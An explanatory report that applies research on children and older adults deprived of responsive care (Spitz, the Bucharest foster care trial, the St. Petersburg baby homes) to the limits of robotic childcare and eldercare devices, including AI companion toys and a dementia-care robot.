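# What deprivation studies reveal about the limits of robotic childcare and eldercare

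## What are robotic caregivers, and what does "deprivation" mean here?

Robotic caregivers are robots and AI devices that do part of a carer's work by providing physical help, supervision, conversation or comfort. Families use some of them with children and others with older adults, and some care homes use them too. Parents or care-home managers usually decide whether to use one, and they have to consider what someone could still lack if a machine can keep them fed, safe and occupied.

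Research on that question predates robotic caregivers. From the 1940s onwards, psychologists and psychiatrists studied orphanages whose staff met children's physical needs but offered little else. The early work was clinical description, and later work includes a randomised trial in Bucharest. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, whose ideas became attachment theory, observed in a 1952 report to the World Health Organization that most children in institutions had no chance to form a stable relationship with a carer, even where the institution met their physical needs. Researchers have also studied older adults in residential care, using different methods and outcomes. "Deprivation" has more than one meaning in these studies, and the differences matter when applying the findings to robots.

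### Material and psychosocial deprivation

Care is materially adequate when food, hygiene, medical treatment, safety and equipment are acceptable, regardless of the quality of human contact. A care home can meet all of these standards while a resident goes a week without a real conversation. Psychosocial deprivation is a lack of warm, responsive and stable relationships, whether or not material care is also lacking. Global deprivation is a severe lack of both material care and relationships.

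The terms for deprivation used here follow *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children*, in which the psychologist Robert McCall roughly classifies institutions for infants and young children by how severe the deprivation was. The globally depriving institutions are mainly the Romanian orphanages of the 1990s, which were severely deficient in every physical and psychosocial respect. In the psychosocially depriving ones, medical care, sanitation, nutrition, safety and toys were at least minimally acceptable, but the children lacked warm, responsive interaction with a few stable carers and often had little stimulation of any kind. A third group contains institutions that fall somewhere in between or whose conditions were not recorded well enough to classify.

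McCall gives 10 to 30 children per caregiver for the globally depriving institutions and three to six for the psychosocially depriving ones. The second ratio is close to that of an ordinary day nursery, but nursery children go home in the evening to the same one or two people, so staffing ratios probably leave out much of the problem.

Psychosocially depriving institutions are the more useful comparison for robotic care, because a robot that works properly would leave nobody hungry or untreated. In globally depriving orphanages, the effects of neglect are very hard to separate from those of malnutrition and untreated illness. McCall points out, however, that researchers classified most institutions from narrative reports, and that until recently almost nobody had measured how carers and children in them interacted. Many studies record only whether a child had been in an institution. McCall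 also warns against extending results from the orphanages in the literature to all orphanages, even within one country. Applying those results to a robot in a family home requires a much larger extrapolation.

The classification also doesn't cover old age. An infant in a poor orphanage may never acquire abilities that depend on other people, whereas an 85-year-old in a poor care home has already acquired them and stands to lose company, habits and perhaps health. For older adults, it is useful to distinguish social isolation, which is having little contact with others, from loneliness, which is the felt gap between the contact someone has and the contact they want. Either can occur without the other, as with a widower who is lonely despite daily visitors or a recluse who is content.

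### Contingency, sensitivity, attachment and the secure base

The psychosocially depriving orphanages lacked, in McCall's wording, "warm, sensitive, contingently responsive interactions with a few stable and consistent caregivers". A machine might well provide some of these elements but not others.

Contingency means that a response depends on, and promptly follows, what the other person just did. A baby babbles, her father babbles back, and she babbles again. If he made the same sounds on a fixed schedule, she would hear the same noises, but they would no longer be responses to her. Contingency alone is a modest requirement, since even a doorbell responds promptly when someone presses it.

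Sensitivity requires more than contingency. A sensitive carer notices a person's signals, reads them correctly and answers them promptly and appropriately. If a baby turns her head away halfway through a game of peekaboo, one adult might lean in and play harder, while another might judge that she has had enough for the moment and wait until she looks back. Both responses are contingent because both adults respond to her at once, but only the second is sensitive.

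Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular carer. Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt, in *Strange Carers*, a commentary on robots as carers for children, list what sets it apart from friendship and other social ties:

- the child prefers this person to others, especially when something is uncertain or frightening;
- the two have a history together, from which the child has built up expectations;
- there are only a few such people in the child's life, and each is a distinct individual whom the child would not simply swap for another;
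- the child uses the person as a secure base;
- the child grieves when the person is lost.

A toddler shows the first of these when she trips at a birthday party and walks past four kind adults to reach her grandmother, who may not be the best in the room at comforting children.

A secure base is a carer whom a child explores from and returns to for comfort. At a playground, a two-year-old might head for the slide, glance back at the carer on the bench, go on, and run back when a dog barks. Petters and colleagues argue that a good secure base figure actively helps the child, for example by guiding the child's attention, explaining things, clearing away obstacles and helping the child decide whether an odd experience was typical or a fluke.

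They also separate the existence of a bond from its security, which they define as confidence that the carer will be available, responsive and competent. A child can be deeply attached to a parent but have learned not to count on that parent. So if a child clings to a toy robot, an observer can infer very little from the clinging alone about whether the child feels secure with it.

Attachment and security take time to build, which is why continuity of care, meaning the same few carers over months and years, comes up so often in research on institutions. A child looked after by a rota of strangers could receive sensitive care at every hour of the day and still have no particular person to become attached to.

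### The machines in use in 2026

Engineers and ethicists usually divide care robots into physically assistive robots, which help with fetching, carrying and lifting, and socially assistive robots, which interact with people or help them interact with one another. The categories overlap, according to *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications. The review counted only movable machines with a physical body as robots, which excludes a voice assistant on a shelf and probably a plush toy that talks but cannot move. Both do some of a carer's work, so it makes sense to include them among robotic caregivers.

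Researchers discuss a much wider range of childcare robots than shops sell. Evers and Farisco's *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development* describes them as devices that help parents and other carers look after children, with possible functions ranging from remote monitoring and lessons to feeding and changing nappies. The products families were buying in 2026 were mostly conversational toys, which are robots or plush characters with a built-in chatbot and sometimes a camera. According to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, sellers listed these toys for ages three and up and promoted some as an alternative to screen time.

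*Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) describes several talking toys. The Miko 3, a small $300 robot with a screen for a face, recognises faces and voices, tells stories, runs games and is marketed as a "companion". Curio makes Wi-Fi plush toys that hold what the company calls "endless" conversations. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear for children as young as three, costs about $100 and contains a removable box that holds unscripted conversations using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. None of these toys feeds, washes or lifts a child. They respond quickly to what the child has just said, so contingency is the one item on the list above that they clearly supply.

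California has passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York has passed a five-year one for toys aimed at children 12 and under, starting on 22 February (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). By early December 2026, Amazon had removed toys by Miko, Curio and at least six other brands, but it still sold AI companions for adults.

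Machines for older adults are more varied. The closest thing many older people have to a caregiving robot is still a smart speaker with a voice assistant, as O'Brien (2026) notes in the Associated Press story *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*. Besides smart speakers, there are four main kinds.

Robot pets give people something to stroke, hold or talk to. Talker News' *Can a robot rabbit toy that uses AI help combat loneliness?* (2026) describes one that its developers intend for both lonely older people and children. When a robotics laboratory at the University of New Hampshire asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units what sort of home robot they would like, many preferred something like an animal.

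Talking dolls, such as South Korea's Hyodol, are similar to robotic caregivers. *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news feature, summarises a 2026 interview-style study in which older people living alone treated the doll as a person. Some drew emotional support from it, but the researchers also saw over-reliance, frustration, and anxiety about the doll and its owner having to look after each other.

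Tabletop companions sit in one place and talk. The usual example is ElliQ, which swivels on its base. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) was recruiting older adults for a study of it. *UTMB study explores how a robot could help older adults manage health* (UTMB, 2026) lists reminders and wellness check-ins among ElliQ's functions.

Mobile assistants move around the building. Giraff is a telepresence robot that can drive to a person for a video call, so the company it provides is human. Pepper, a talking humanoid, has worked in care facilities as a fitness instructor and storyteller. But O'Brien reports that humanoids for the home are still far from useful in most houses and could hurt a frail person by falling over.

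### A robot in a New Hampshire apartment

Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him, and the couple could not find enough home care staff. Their robot, which they call Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a telescoping gripper. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs it with funding from the US National Institute on Aging.

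As O'Brien describes it, Robbie spends much of the day on a charger and rolls out several times. It plays a yes-or-no question about exercise, and if Brian agrees, its screen switches to a workout video. It prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take medicine, and gives him reminders in the evening. When he goes into the bathroom, it prompts him to wash. Brian said he could not remember to wash his face, and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him for long, but now she goes out for them herself. The standard Stretch 4 can also fetch a water bottle, hold it while someone drinks through a straw, and help read the small print on a prescription.

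Robbie prompts Brian to wash but does not wash him. It follows a written protocol that hangs on the couple's wall, and 林 points out that people still set the goals of care, judge symptoms, change medication and handle emergencies. The maker, Hello Robot, lists the robot at $29,950 but does not currently sell it to individuals for home assistance. Home use happens in small trials with engineers and occupational therapists involved. Sanborn (2025) reports in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* that the university's pilot covers five families for about six months each, and quotes the project's technical lead, Momotaz Begum, calling the robot "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". The team planned a randomised trial to follow. Until there is one, the Marquis household shows that the arrangement can work for one couple, but not how often it would work or how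 it compares with other care.

The project illustrates the difference between contingency and sensitivity. The washing prompt is contingent, since it comes only after Brian has entered the bathroom. In another case the team set the system to suggest a walk whenever the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit, so that prompt depended on the weather and hardly at all on the man. One participant asked for a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes before walking. It still worked exactly as he had requested, but he later found it intrusive, because he knew he could manage and the reminder was wearing away his sense of independence. Sanborn quotes the project's ethics researcher, Jing Wang, on the remedy, which was for the team and the participants to decide together what the robot should do, so the sensitivity came from people.

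### Sole care and supplementary care

A robot can provide sole care, in which it does nearly all of the caring for someone, or supplementary care, in which people continue to provide care as well. The same device can serve in either arrangement, and most of the disagreement about robotic carers is hard to follow unless it is clear which one the speaker means. Evers and Farisco ask whether a robot complements human carers or replaces them, and propose judging any use by the type of care, its context and its extent.

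Petters and colleagues compare the parent and robot in the supplementary arrangement to a doctor and a nurse. The parent is responsible for the overall plan, and the robot works within instructions, with some freedom and a clear rule for when to hand control back. They expect that a child in such a home would form an attachment to the parent and not to the robot. They think robots will not be capable enough in the near term to be the sole carers of infants.

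The Marquis household is a case of supplementary care, though not a clear-cut one. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," Brenda told the AP about going out to a mahjong game, and for those hours the robot is the only carer in the apartment. Over a week, she still provides most of Brian's care. The classification depends on the robot's share of all care over time, which an afternoon out changes little but which would change a lot if the robot were alone with Brian for most of every day.

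Supplementary care can also reduce human contact unintentionally. Displacement is the human contact a person loses because of a machine. A talking rabbit displaces a parent if it tells a child's only bedtime story while the parent answers email, but not if it tells a second story after the parent's. Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, has ruled out AI versions of its characters on these grounds; its chief executive, quoted by Giella, said that an AI Elmo risked "competing with the important connection between adult and child". The effect on Brian's contact with Brenda is less clear. She spends fewer hours in the next room, but she may be better company when she gets back, and O'Brien gives no figures for either.

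This report examines an argument that applies findings about institutions to machines. Noel and Amanda Sharkey made a version of it about robot nannies in 2010. If people in institutions that met their material needs were harmed by a lack of warm, responsive and lasting relationships, then a machine that provides only material care would expose the people in its care to the same harm. A machine that also responds to them would prevent that harm only to the extent that its responses serve the same function as a human carer's.

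## What happens to young children raised in institutions?

In 1945, the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a foundling home with babies in a prison nursery. His study made famous the claim that children in institutions did badly even when staff kept them fed and clean. It was very influential but not very rigorous. A randomised trial in Bucharest later tested much the same idea properly, but a large survey in five poorer countries found that orphans in institutions were no worse off than orphans outside them.

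### Spitz's two institutions

*What Do Babies Need to Thrive?* (Rowold, 2018) places the nursery in upstate New York and the foundling home in Mexico. In the nursery, convicted mothers looked after their own babies full time. In the foundling home, wet nurses fed the babies for about three months. After weaning, the babies had very little contact with anyone because each nurse looked after eight of them. According to *Of monkeys and men* (van Rosmalen, van der Horst and van der Veer, 2012), the foundlings also had hardly any toys, never left their cots and could see only the ceiling.

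Spitz studied 69 babies in the nursery and 61 in the foundling home, along with smaller groups who lived with their families. His test gave a developmental quotient, which compares what a baby can do with what is usual at that age. An average baby scores 100.

| Where the babies lived | Mean quotient, first four months of life | Mean quotient, last four months of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional families in a city | 133 | 131 |
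| Families in a poor fishing village | 107 | 108 |
| Prison nursery | 101.5 | 105 |
| Foundling home | 124 | 72 |

A measles epidemic killed 23 children in the home, and according to Spitz's follow-up report, 37 per cent of the foundlings died over two years. Of the 21 children still there at the end, aged between two and four, about half could eat with a spoon and only one spoke in whole sentences.

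Spitz concluded that the babies in the foundling home deteriorated because they had lost their mothers. He accepted that the home was physically poorer than the nursery, but he thought a good relationship with a mother could make up for a lack of toys and movement. His comparison cannot establish that losing their mothers was the cause, because the nursery babies had mothers, toys and room to move, while the foundlings had none of these.

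Pinneau (1955), in *The infantile disorders of hospitalism and anaclitic depression*, attacked Spitz's methods. According to van Rosmalen and colleagues' summary, he found a large number of inaccuracies, errors and inconsistencies in Spitz's papers. Such problems are easy to find. Spitz did not make clear whether he had tested the same babies at both ages, and a drop from 124 to 72 means much less if they were different babies. His first paper listed 61 infants in the foundling home, but the follow-up started from 91. In 1949 he and Katherine Wolf reported that about 100 of 170 infants in the nursery habitually rocked themselves, though he had earlier described the nursery as full of lively children. Van Rosmalen and colleagues advise taking all his numbers "with a pinch of salt", but they admire his clinical description of a lonely baby.

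From the 1890s, doctors used the word "hospitalism" for the very high death rates among babies in institutions. Rowold describes how German paediatricians brought those rates down with strict hygiene and breast milk. When Arthur Schlossmann arrived in Düsseldorf in 1906, the local orphanage had an infant death rate of 71.5 per cent. In the infant hospital he set up there, which also took in sick foundlings, the rate between 1907 and 1912 was 16.8 per cent. Schlossmann declared the problem of institutional care solved, which was a reasonable claim if survival was the only test.

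In the early 1930s, Wolf and the psychologist Hildegard Durfee studied how babies developed in several institutions. Babies in the most hygienic ones led monotonous lives with little human contact, and babies did best where their mothers were present. But Durfee and Wolf thought trained nurses could fill the mother's role if they were responsible for the babies' emotional well-being. A decade later, Spitz held that more than three months without a mother or a good substitute did irreparable damage.

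### A lottery in Bucharest

Spitz's biggest problem, which better record-keeping would not have solved, was that babies end up in institutions for reasons such as illness, disability or family poverty, any of which can affect development on its own. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with this by drawing lots to decide which children went into foster care. It is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care.

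The researchers began in 2001 and recruited 136 children from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest. The children were 22 months old on average, and the youngest was six months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* explains that a paediatrician first excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormally small or large head. The team then assigned the children to two groups by drawing slips of paper from a hat, with siblings on the same slip so that they stayed together. Half the children went to foster families and half received "care as usual", which at first generally meant staying in the institution. The team also recruited 72 local children who had never lived in an institution.

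Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers and their Romanian collaborators built and paid for a foster network. Foster parents went through background checks and training, which covered how children from institutions typically behave. The project, which was not designed to raise IQ, encouraged them to commit to the child and respond warmly.

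The obvious ethical objection is that the researchers left half of the children in institutions they had good reason to think were bad for them. In their defence, almost no foster places existed before the project created some, so the lottery did not take a place away from anyone. That defence gets weaker as a trial goes on and other families become available, so the team adopted a policy of not interfering if the authorities found a home for a child in the care-as-usual group.

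The study had other safeguards. The local Commissions on Child Protection in Bucharest and ethics boards at the lead investigators' three American universities approved it. Each child's legal guardian signed a consent form. The trial ended when the children reached 54 months, and local government took over the foster network. At 18, the participants consented for themselves, and a safety board in Bucharest reviewed the assessments.

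Because the researchers did not interfere with later placements, the groups did not stay separate. The Romanian government created its own foster care, and many care-as-usual children eventually moved into it. Some foster children returned to institutions, and some children from both groups went back to their biological parents. By about age 12, children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Of the 49 foster group members tested at 18, only 20 had stayed with their original foster family.

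The researchers handled these moves with intention-to-treat analysis, which compares children by the group they drew from the hat, wherever they later lived. A child who spent ten years with a foster family could therefore still count as "care as usual". Comparing children by where they actually lived could make foster care look better than it is, because only the draw was random and foster parents may be more likely to give up a child with severe difficulties.

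However, when children move between groups, the estimated effect of family care is usually too small. For example, if family care added 10 points to a child's score, and everyone in the foster group and 30 per cent of the other group received it, the group averages would differ by only 7 points.

The team also lost participants over time, and tested 95 of the original 136 at age 18. At the start of the study, those missing had not differed significantly from the rest in development, age, sex or ethnicity. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, rates each of the six Bucharest reports it covers as raising "some concerns" about bias.

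### What foster care changed

At 18, the foster care group had a mean IQ of about 73 and the care-as-usual group about 65. Humphreys and colleagues estimate the effect of foster care at 9 points. Their method allows for participants too impaired to take the test, so the estimated effects below differ slightly from the differences between group means.

| Score at 18 | Foster care | Care as usual | Estimated effect of foster care | Never in an institution |
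|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 73.5 | 64.7 | 9.0 | 94.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 76.4 | 65.9 | 11.1 | 95.0 |
| Processing speed | 79.2 | 71.9 | 7.8 | 95.7 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 76.8 | 71.3 | 6.1 (not significant) | 96.0 |
| Working memory | 81.8 | 74.4 | 7.9 (not significant) | 97.0 |

With so few participants, the 9-point estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 1 point to 17. When the team adjusted for the children's development before the draw, the effect fell to 7.3 points and was only just statistically significant. The consistency of the gap over time is more convincing. IQ gains from early childhood programmes typically fade, but the Bucharest groups differed by 5.3 to 8.6 points at earlier ages and still differed nearly 14 years after the trial ended.

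Even after foster care, the foster group averaged about 21 points below the young people who had never lived in an institution. Children were not randomly assigned to these two groups, however, and the groups may have differed in prenatal care and early nutrition, so institutional life may account for only part of the gap.

Humphreys and colleagues also investigated how foster care had raised IQ. The team had filmed each child with a preferred carer at 30 and 42 months. Observers rated the carer's sensitivity, stimulation and positive regard, and marked carers down for seeming flat or detached. Differences in this rating statistically accounted for 49 per cent of foster care's effect on IQ at 18.

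Attachment security accounted for 71 per cent. The team had measured it at 42 months with the Strange Situation, in which a carer briefly leaves a child and observers watch how the child behaves when the carer returns. The two percentages overlap because better care also made secure attachment more likely. Height, weight, head circumference, motor development and hormonal response to stress did not account for a significant share.

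These figures support the idea that relationships accounted for much of the benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the 9 points. The lottery determined which children went to foster care, but not which of them got sensitive carers. A bright, easy toddler may draw better responses from adults and also do well on a test at 18, without those responses causing the higher score. Foster families may also have offered better food, schools or neighbourhoods, and Humphreys and colleagues could not rule out these explanations.

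Attachment is often poor in institutions generally. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites a 60 per cent rate of disorganised attachment among institutionalised children, against 15 to 24 per cent in a comparison population. A child with disorganised attachment has no consistent way of getting comfort from a carer, and might walk towards her and then freeze. Changes of carer are one likely reason. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that children in the Bucharest care-as-usual group often went through several inside the institution.

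The Bucharest team also found effects on mental health. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that foster care reduced irritability at 16. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that severely neglected children were more sensitive to later stress, and presents foster care as a protection against this. Irritability and sensitivity to stress are not diagnoses, but they can make adolescence harder for the whole household.

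In a 2026 paper, Megan Hare and colleagues studied adaptive functioning, the practical skills a person needs to live independently. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the care-as-usual group, at nearly 19, functioned on average at the level of a 12.5-year-old, and the foster group at the level of a 15.2-year-old. The foster group's advantage was clearest in communication and social skills, but both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution.

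Hare and colleagues found that the quality of care at ages 12 and 16 accounted for part of the difference. If so, care after the first few years also mattered. But two staff members who knew the family made each rating, and their impression of how the teenager was doing could easily have influenced it.

The effects on physical health are less straightforward. Children often grow quickly when they move to better care, and this catch-up growth may carry its own risks. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026) covers 139 people from the project at an average age of 22.6. Those who had lived in institutions processed fats less well than those who had not, but the foster group had higher body mass indexes and larger waists than the care-as-usual group.

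The participants whose body mass index had risen fastest since infancy came mostly from the foster group. These fast gainers had the highest rate of metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes. A good home may therefore have improved these children's minds and relationships while leaving some with a weight problem that doctors should watch.

### How much did age at placement matter?

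The Bucharest results count against Spitz's belief that nobody could repair damage from the first year. The average child was nearly two at the time of the draw, and foster care still made a lasting difference. But *Early stress exposure*, a review of research on attachment problems, noted that the first cognitive results suggested early removal from the institution was especially important.

By age 18, the evidence that earlier placement helped was modest. Within the foster group, each month's delay in placement was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, or roughly 5 points for a six-month delay. The result had borderline statistical significance, and age at placement explained only 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. The pattern was a gradual decline, with no age after which foster care stopped helping. However, the English and Romanian Adoptees study, which followed children into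 British homes, found much better recovery among those who had left deprivation before six months of age.

The effect of age at placement is also hard to separate from the effect of time spent in an institution. Most of the children had lived in institutions since early infancy, so a child who left at 30 months had usually spent about two years longer there than one who left at six months. The harm could depend on the age at which a child lacks a responsive carer or on how long the child goes without one.

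What happened after placement seems to have mattered too. Children who stayed with one foster family until age 18 had the greatest long-term IQ gains. The researchers did not assign anyone to a stable home, and children with lower IQs may have been harder to keep in one, so here too the causation could run in either direction. But the finding fits the idea that continuous care does some good for as long as it lasts.

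### Results from other countries

Researchers have also found developmental delays among institutionalised children outside Bucharest. For a 2020 Lancet commission on institutionalisation, the psychologist Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues pooled studies from many countries. They found moderately large delays in every area of development they examined, and larger delays after longer stays, according to *Child mental health after institutional care in Azerbaijan*. One would expect this pattern if institutions cause the harm, but it would also appear if the children with the most problems waited longest for a family. Pooling the studies does not rule out the second explanation.

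An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies in 19 countries found that children raised in institutions scored about 20 IQ points lower than children raised in families. Those who entered institutions at younger ages did worse. The pattern also holds in rich countries. *Development and Health of Adults Formerly Placed in Infant Care Institutions* (Lannen, Sand and colleagues, 2021) describes 420 children, mostly under three, who lived in 12 infant institutions in Zurich between 1958 and 1961. They had significant delays in thinking, movement and social development. Researchers saw 143 of them again about ten years later and found continuing difficulties, including depression, problems at school and repetitive movements.

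Four of the countries in the IQ meta-analysis ranked medium or low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In three of them, however, children in institutions did not differ in IQ from children in families. Whetten, Ostermann and colleagues (2009) pointed this out in *A Comparison of the Wellbeing of Orphans and Abandoned Children Ages 6–12*, and their own study took place in countries that also ranked medium or low.

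### Where institutions did no worse

The study, called Positive Outcomes for Orphans, compared 1,357 children in institutions with 1,480 orphaned or abandoned children in the surrounding communities, all aged 6 to 12. The six sites were in Cambodia, Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and two parts of India. Whetten and colleagues tried to list every institution in each area and approached them in random order. They ended up with 83 institutions, whereas many earlier studies had relied on a handful.

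The children in institutions did as well as those in the community or slightly better. About 20 per cent had had a fever, cough or diarrhoea in the previous two weeks, compared with 41 per cent of the community children. They remembered 7.8 items on average from a 15-item shopping list, compared with 7.2, and did a little better on reasoning puzzles. Their carers reported slightly fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties. Height for age was about the same in both groups.

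Most of these differences are small. Whether a child lived in an institution explained only 0.3 to 7 per cent of the variation in the outcomes that the team modelled, while differences among children within the same institution or neighbourhood explained 64 to 87 per cent.

The illness figures are open to doubt because they came from carers. Only 193 institutional carers answered for all 1,357 children, about seven each, so a carer could miss a cough that a grandmother would notice. But the children took the memory and reasoning tests themselves, and the results were consistent with the illness figures. Whetten and colleagues concluded that the findings challenge the policy of treating institutions as a last resort for every child.

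Their results and the Bucharest results can both be right, partly because the children had very different early lives. Only 5 per cent of the institutional children in the survey had entered their institution before the age of two, and three-quarters had entered at five or later. Most had probably lived in a family for several years first, though the team did not ask about earlier stays in other institutions. The Bucharest children had lost, or never had, a family during the period when children usually form their first attachments. Whetten and colleagues say that their findings do not apply to the very young.

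However, the overall result held when the team looked only at children who had spent at least five years in their current home or institution, so recent arrival does not fully explain it. If age is the reason, the explanation is more likely to be age at entry than a short stay.

The institutions were different too. Many had grown out of the local community's efforts to look after orphans. Their carers worked more than 100 hours a week on average, and 37 per cent reported working around the clock. The median of about nine children per carer was no better than the eight babies per nurse in Spitz's foundling home, though these children were much older. Children may cope with sharing a carer if they have the same one every day, but the survey did not measure how warmly the carers responded or how long they stayed in the job.

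Whetten and colleagues point out that children who received better care within Bucharest's institutions had lower rates of reactive attachment disorder, a condition in which a child rarely seeks comfort from anyone. The word "institution" describes a building and its staffing, and children inside can have quite different experiences.

The studies also used different comparison groups. In Bucharest the alternative to an institution was a foster family that the researchers had screened, trained and supported. In the survey it was usually a surviving parent, a grandparent or an aunt or uncle, often in a very poor area. The institutions' advantage was generally larger when the team compared them only with households where no biological parent was the main carer. An institution can therefore be worse than a good foster home but no worse than living with a relative who is struggling to feed another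 child. *Language Outcomes in Adults with a History of Institutionalization* likewise notes that institutions in low-income countries can compare favourably with family care. A robot carer's effect on a child would similarly depend partly on who would otherwise look after the child.

The survey cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because it measured the children only once and the team had no information on why particular children had gone into institutions. Children who lost their parents later, or who were already healthier, may have been more likely to enter them. The survey also did not test attachment directly, so a child could have scored well on every measure without having an adult to turn to when frightened.

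## Was the harm caused by missing response or by something else?

The Bucharest trial shows that foster care as a whole helped the children. But much else changed along with their carers, so the trial can't show how much of the earlier harm came from having nobody to respond to them, which is the question that matters most for robotic care.

There are four main rival explanations:

- Undernutrition may persist even where the menu is good. Gunnar and Reid (2019), in *Early Deprivation Revisited*, point out that crowding spreads disease and intestinal parasites, which, along with stress, can stop a child's gut from absorbing food properly.
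- Prenatal harm, such as a mother's drinking, stress or poor health in pregnancy, may have affected the children before they reached an institution.
- Selection may fill institutions with frailer children. Gunnar and Reid note that in some countries disabled children and children with HIV go into institutions because people believe the institution has more resources for them.
- Lack of stimulation may hold back a baby who lies in a cot all day with nothing to handle, watch or listen to.

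If lack of stimulation is the main cause of the harm, the outlook for robots is fairly good, because a machine can talk, play music and move about without forming a relationship.

### The St. Petersburg baby homes

The most useful evidence comes from three homes in St. Petersburg for children from birth to four. In *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*, Groark, McCall and colleagues judged the homes' food, medicine, hygiene, safety, toys and staffing adequate by American standards. Yet a child could meet 60 to 100 different carers in the first 19 months of life.

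This was mostly a result of the timetable. Carers worked shifts that could last 24 hours or more and then took days off, so a baby would probably not see any of the carers she had seen the day before. Carers also had 56 to 63 days of holiday a year, and about 30 per cent left each year. The homes also moved children to a new group, with new carers, at about 3, 9, 12 and 24 months.

The carers who were there rarely responded to the babies. In three hours of observation, Rifkat Muhamedrahimov, one of the St. Petersburg researchers, found that they spent a total of 1.1 minutes responding to the behaviour of babies aged three to ten months. They let babies cry for 10 to 12 minutes without responding, and did not talk to them while feeding them. Some of this distance was deliberate. Carers thought that children who grew attached would cope worse when they moved to harsher orphanages, and the carers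 also wanted to spare themselves the pain of separation.

The homes had plenty of toys, but many were on shelves the children couldn't reach. So studies of these homes largely rule out poor food and medical care as causes of the harm, but not a lack of stimulation.

The researchers then changed two of the homes. *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (Hawk, McCall and colleagues, 2018) analysed the development of 285 children who arrived after the changes were in place.

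| | Training plus structural changes | Training only | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 86 | 104 | 95 |
| Carers trained to respond warmly and promptly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Children in a carer's charge at one time | About 6 | 12 to 14 or more | 12 to 14 or more |
| Different carers a child saw in a month | About 6 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| Different carers over 19 months or more | About 30 or more | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 |

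An American specialist trained the professionals in each of the two homes, who then taught the carers over 25 working days. Supervisors watched the carers at work and gave them feedback. The training encouraged carers, most of whom had children of their own, to follow a child's lead and behave more like parents.

The structural changes were meant to let relationships form. Each small group got two primary carers, who worked staggered shifts so that one was there for nearly all of the children's waking hours. Children stopped moving to new groups. The home also mixed ages in each group, so a carer who might previously have had a dozen babies to feed at once could play with the toddlers while the babies slept. Twice a day, carers and children had a "family hour" to play without interruptions from visitors or specialists.

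### What changed for the children

Hawk and colleagues' clearest comparison covers babies who entered the homes straight from hospital in their first three months. The researchers used a developmental quotient, the same kind of score Spitz used. In the home with no intervention, babies' scores fell by about 2.2 points a month for personal and social skills and 2.7 for communication. Their cognitive scores stayed roughly level but were very low to begin with. The next table gives the monthly change in the other two homes relative to that one.

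| Skill | Training only | Training plus structural changes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and social | +3.3 points | +5.3 points |
| Communication | +2.5 points | +4.4 points |
| Cognitive | +3.2 points | +1.9 points |

The two intervention homes differed significantly from each other only in personal and social skills. Hawk and colleagues concluded that responsive care helps a baby's thinking even when caregivers keep changing, while social development also needs consistent caregivers. If that is right, a machine that responded well might do some good for early cognitive development even if the child formed no particular attachment to it.

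I would not lean heavily on that division, however.

The structural changes also halved the number of children each carer looked after. In both years after the changes, observers rated carers in that home as more responsive than those in the training-only home, who improved only modestly and not until the second year. So the home with steadier carers also had more sensitive ones, perhaps because carers can read children more easily when they look after six familiar children instead of a dozen unfamiliar ones. The design can't separate the effects of steadiness from those of sensitivity or group size.

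The carers' filmed behaviour also gives only weak support to the argument that a lack of response caused the harm. When a carer's manner with a child became more positive, the child's social and communication scores did not rise any faster, and cognitive scores fell slightly. Cognitive scores rose when the carer and child became more engaged with each other.

In 2003, Groark, McCall and colleagues reported more encouraging early results on interaction from the home with both changes. They predicted what each child would have scored without the changes and compared this with the actual score. Among 46 children filmed with a carer, the carers' warmth and involvement were 10 per cent above prediction, and so was the give-and-take between carer and child. The children were less irritable, but their positive mood did not improve significantly.

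Overall development was about 10 per cent above prediction for typically developing children and 40 per cent above for children with severe disabilities, whom the staff had neglected most.

### Why three homes are not enough

Each version of the programme ran in only one home, and nobody assigned children to the homes at random. In one sense, the study therefore compares three homes rather than 285 children. If the home with both changes had an unusually good manager, its children might have done better under any programme. One of the researchers also worked in that home.

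Babies in the two intervention homes also began about 15 points lower in personal and social skills than those in the comparison home, and very low scores tend to rise on retesting even without intervention. That could explain why they caught up, but it doesn't explain well why babies in the home with both changes overtook those in the comparison home and were about 15 points ahead after five or six months.

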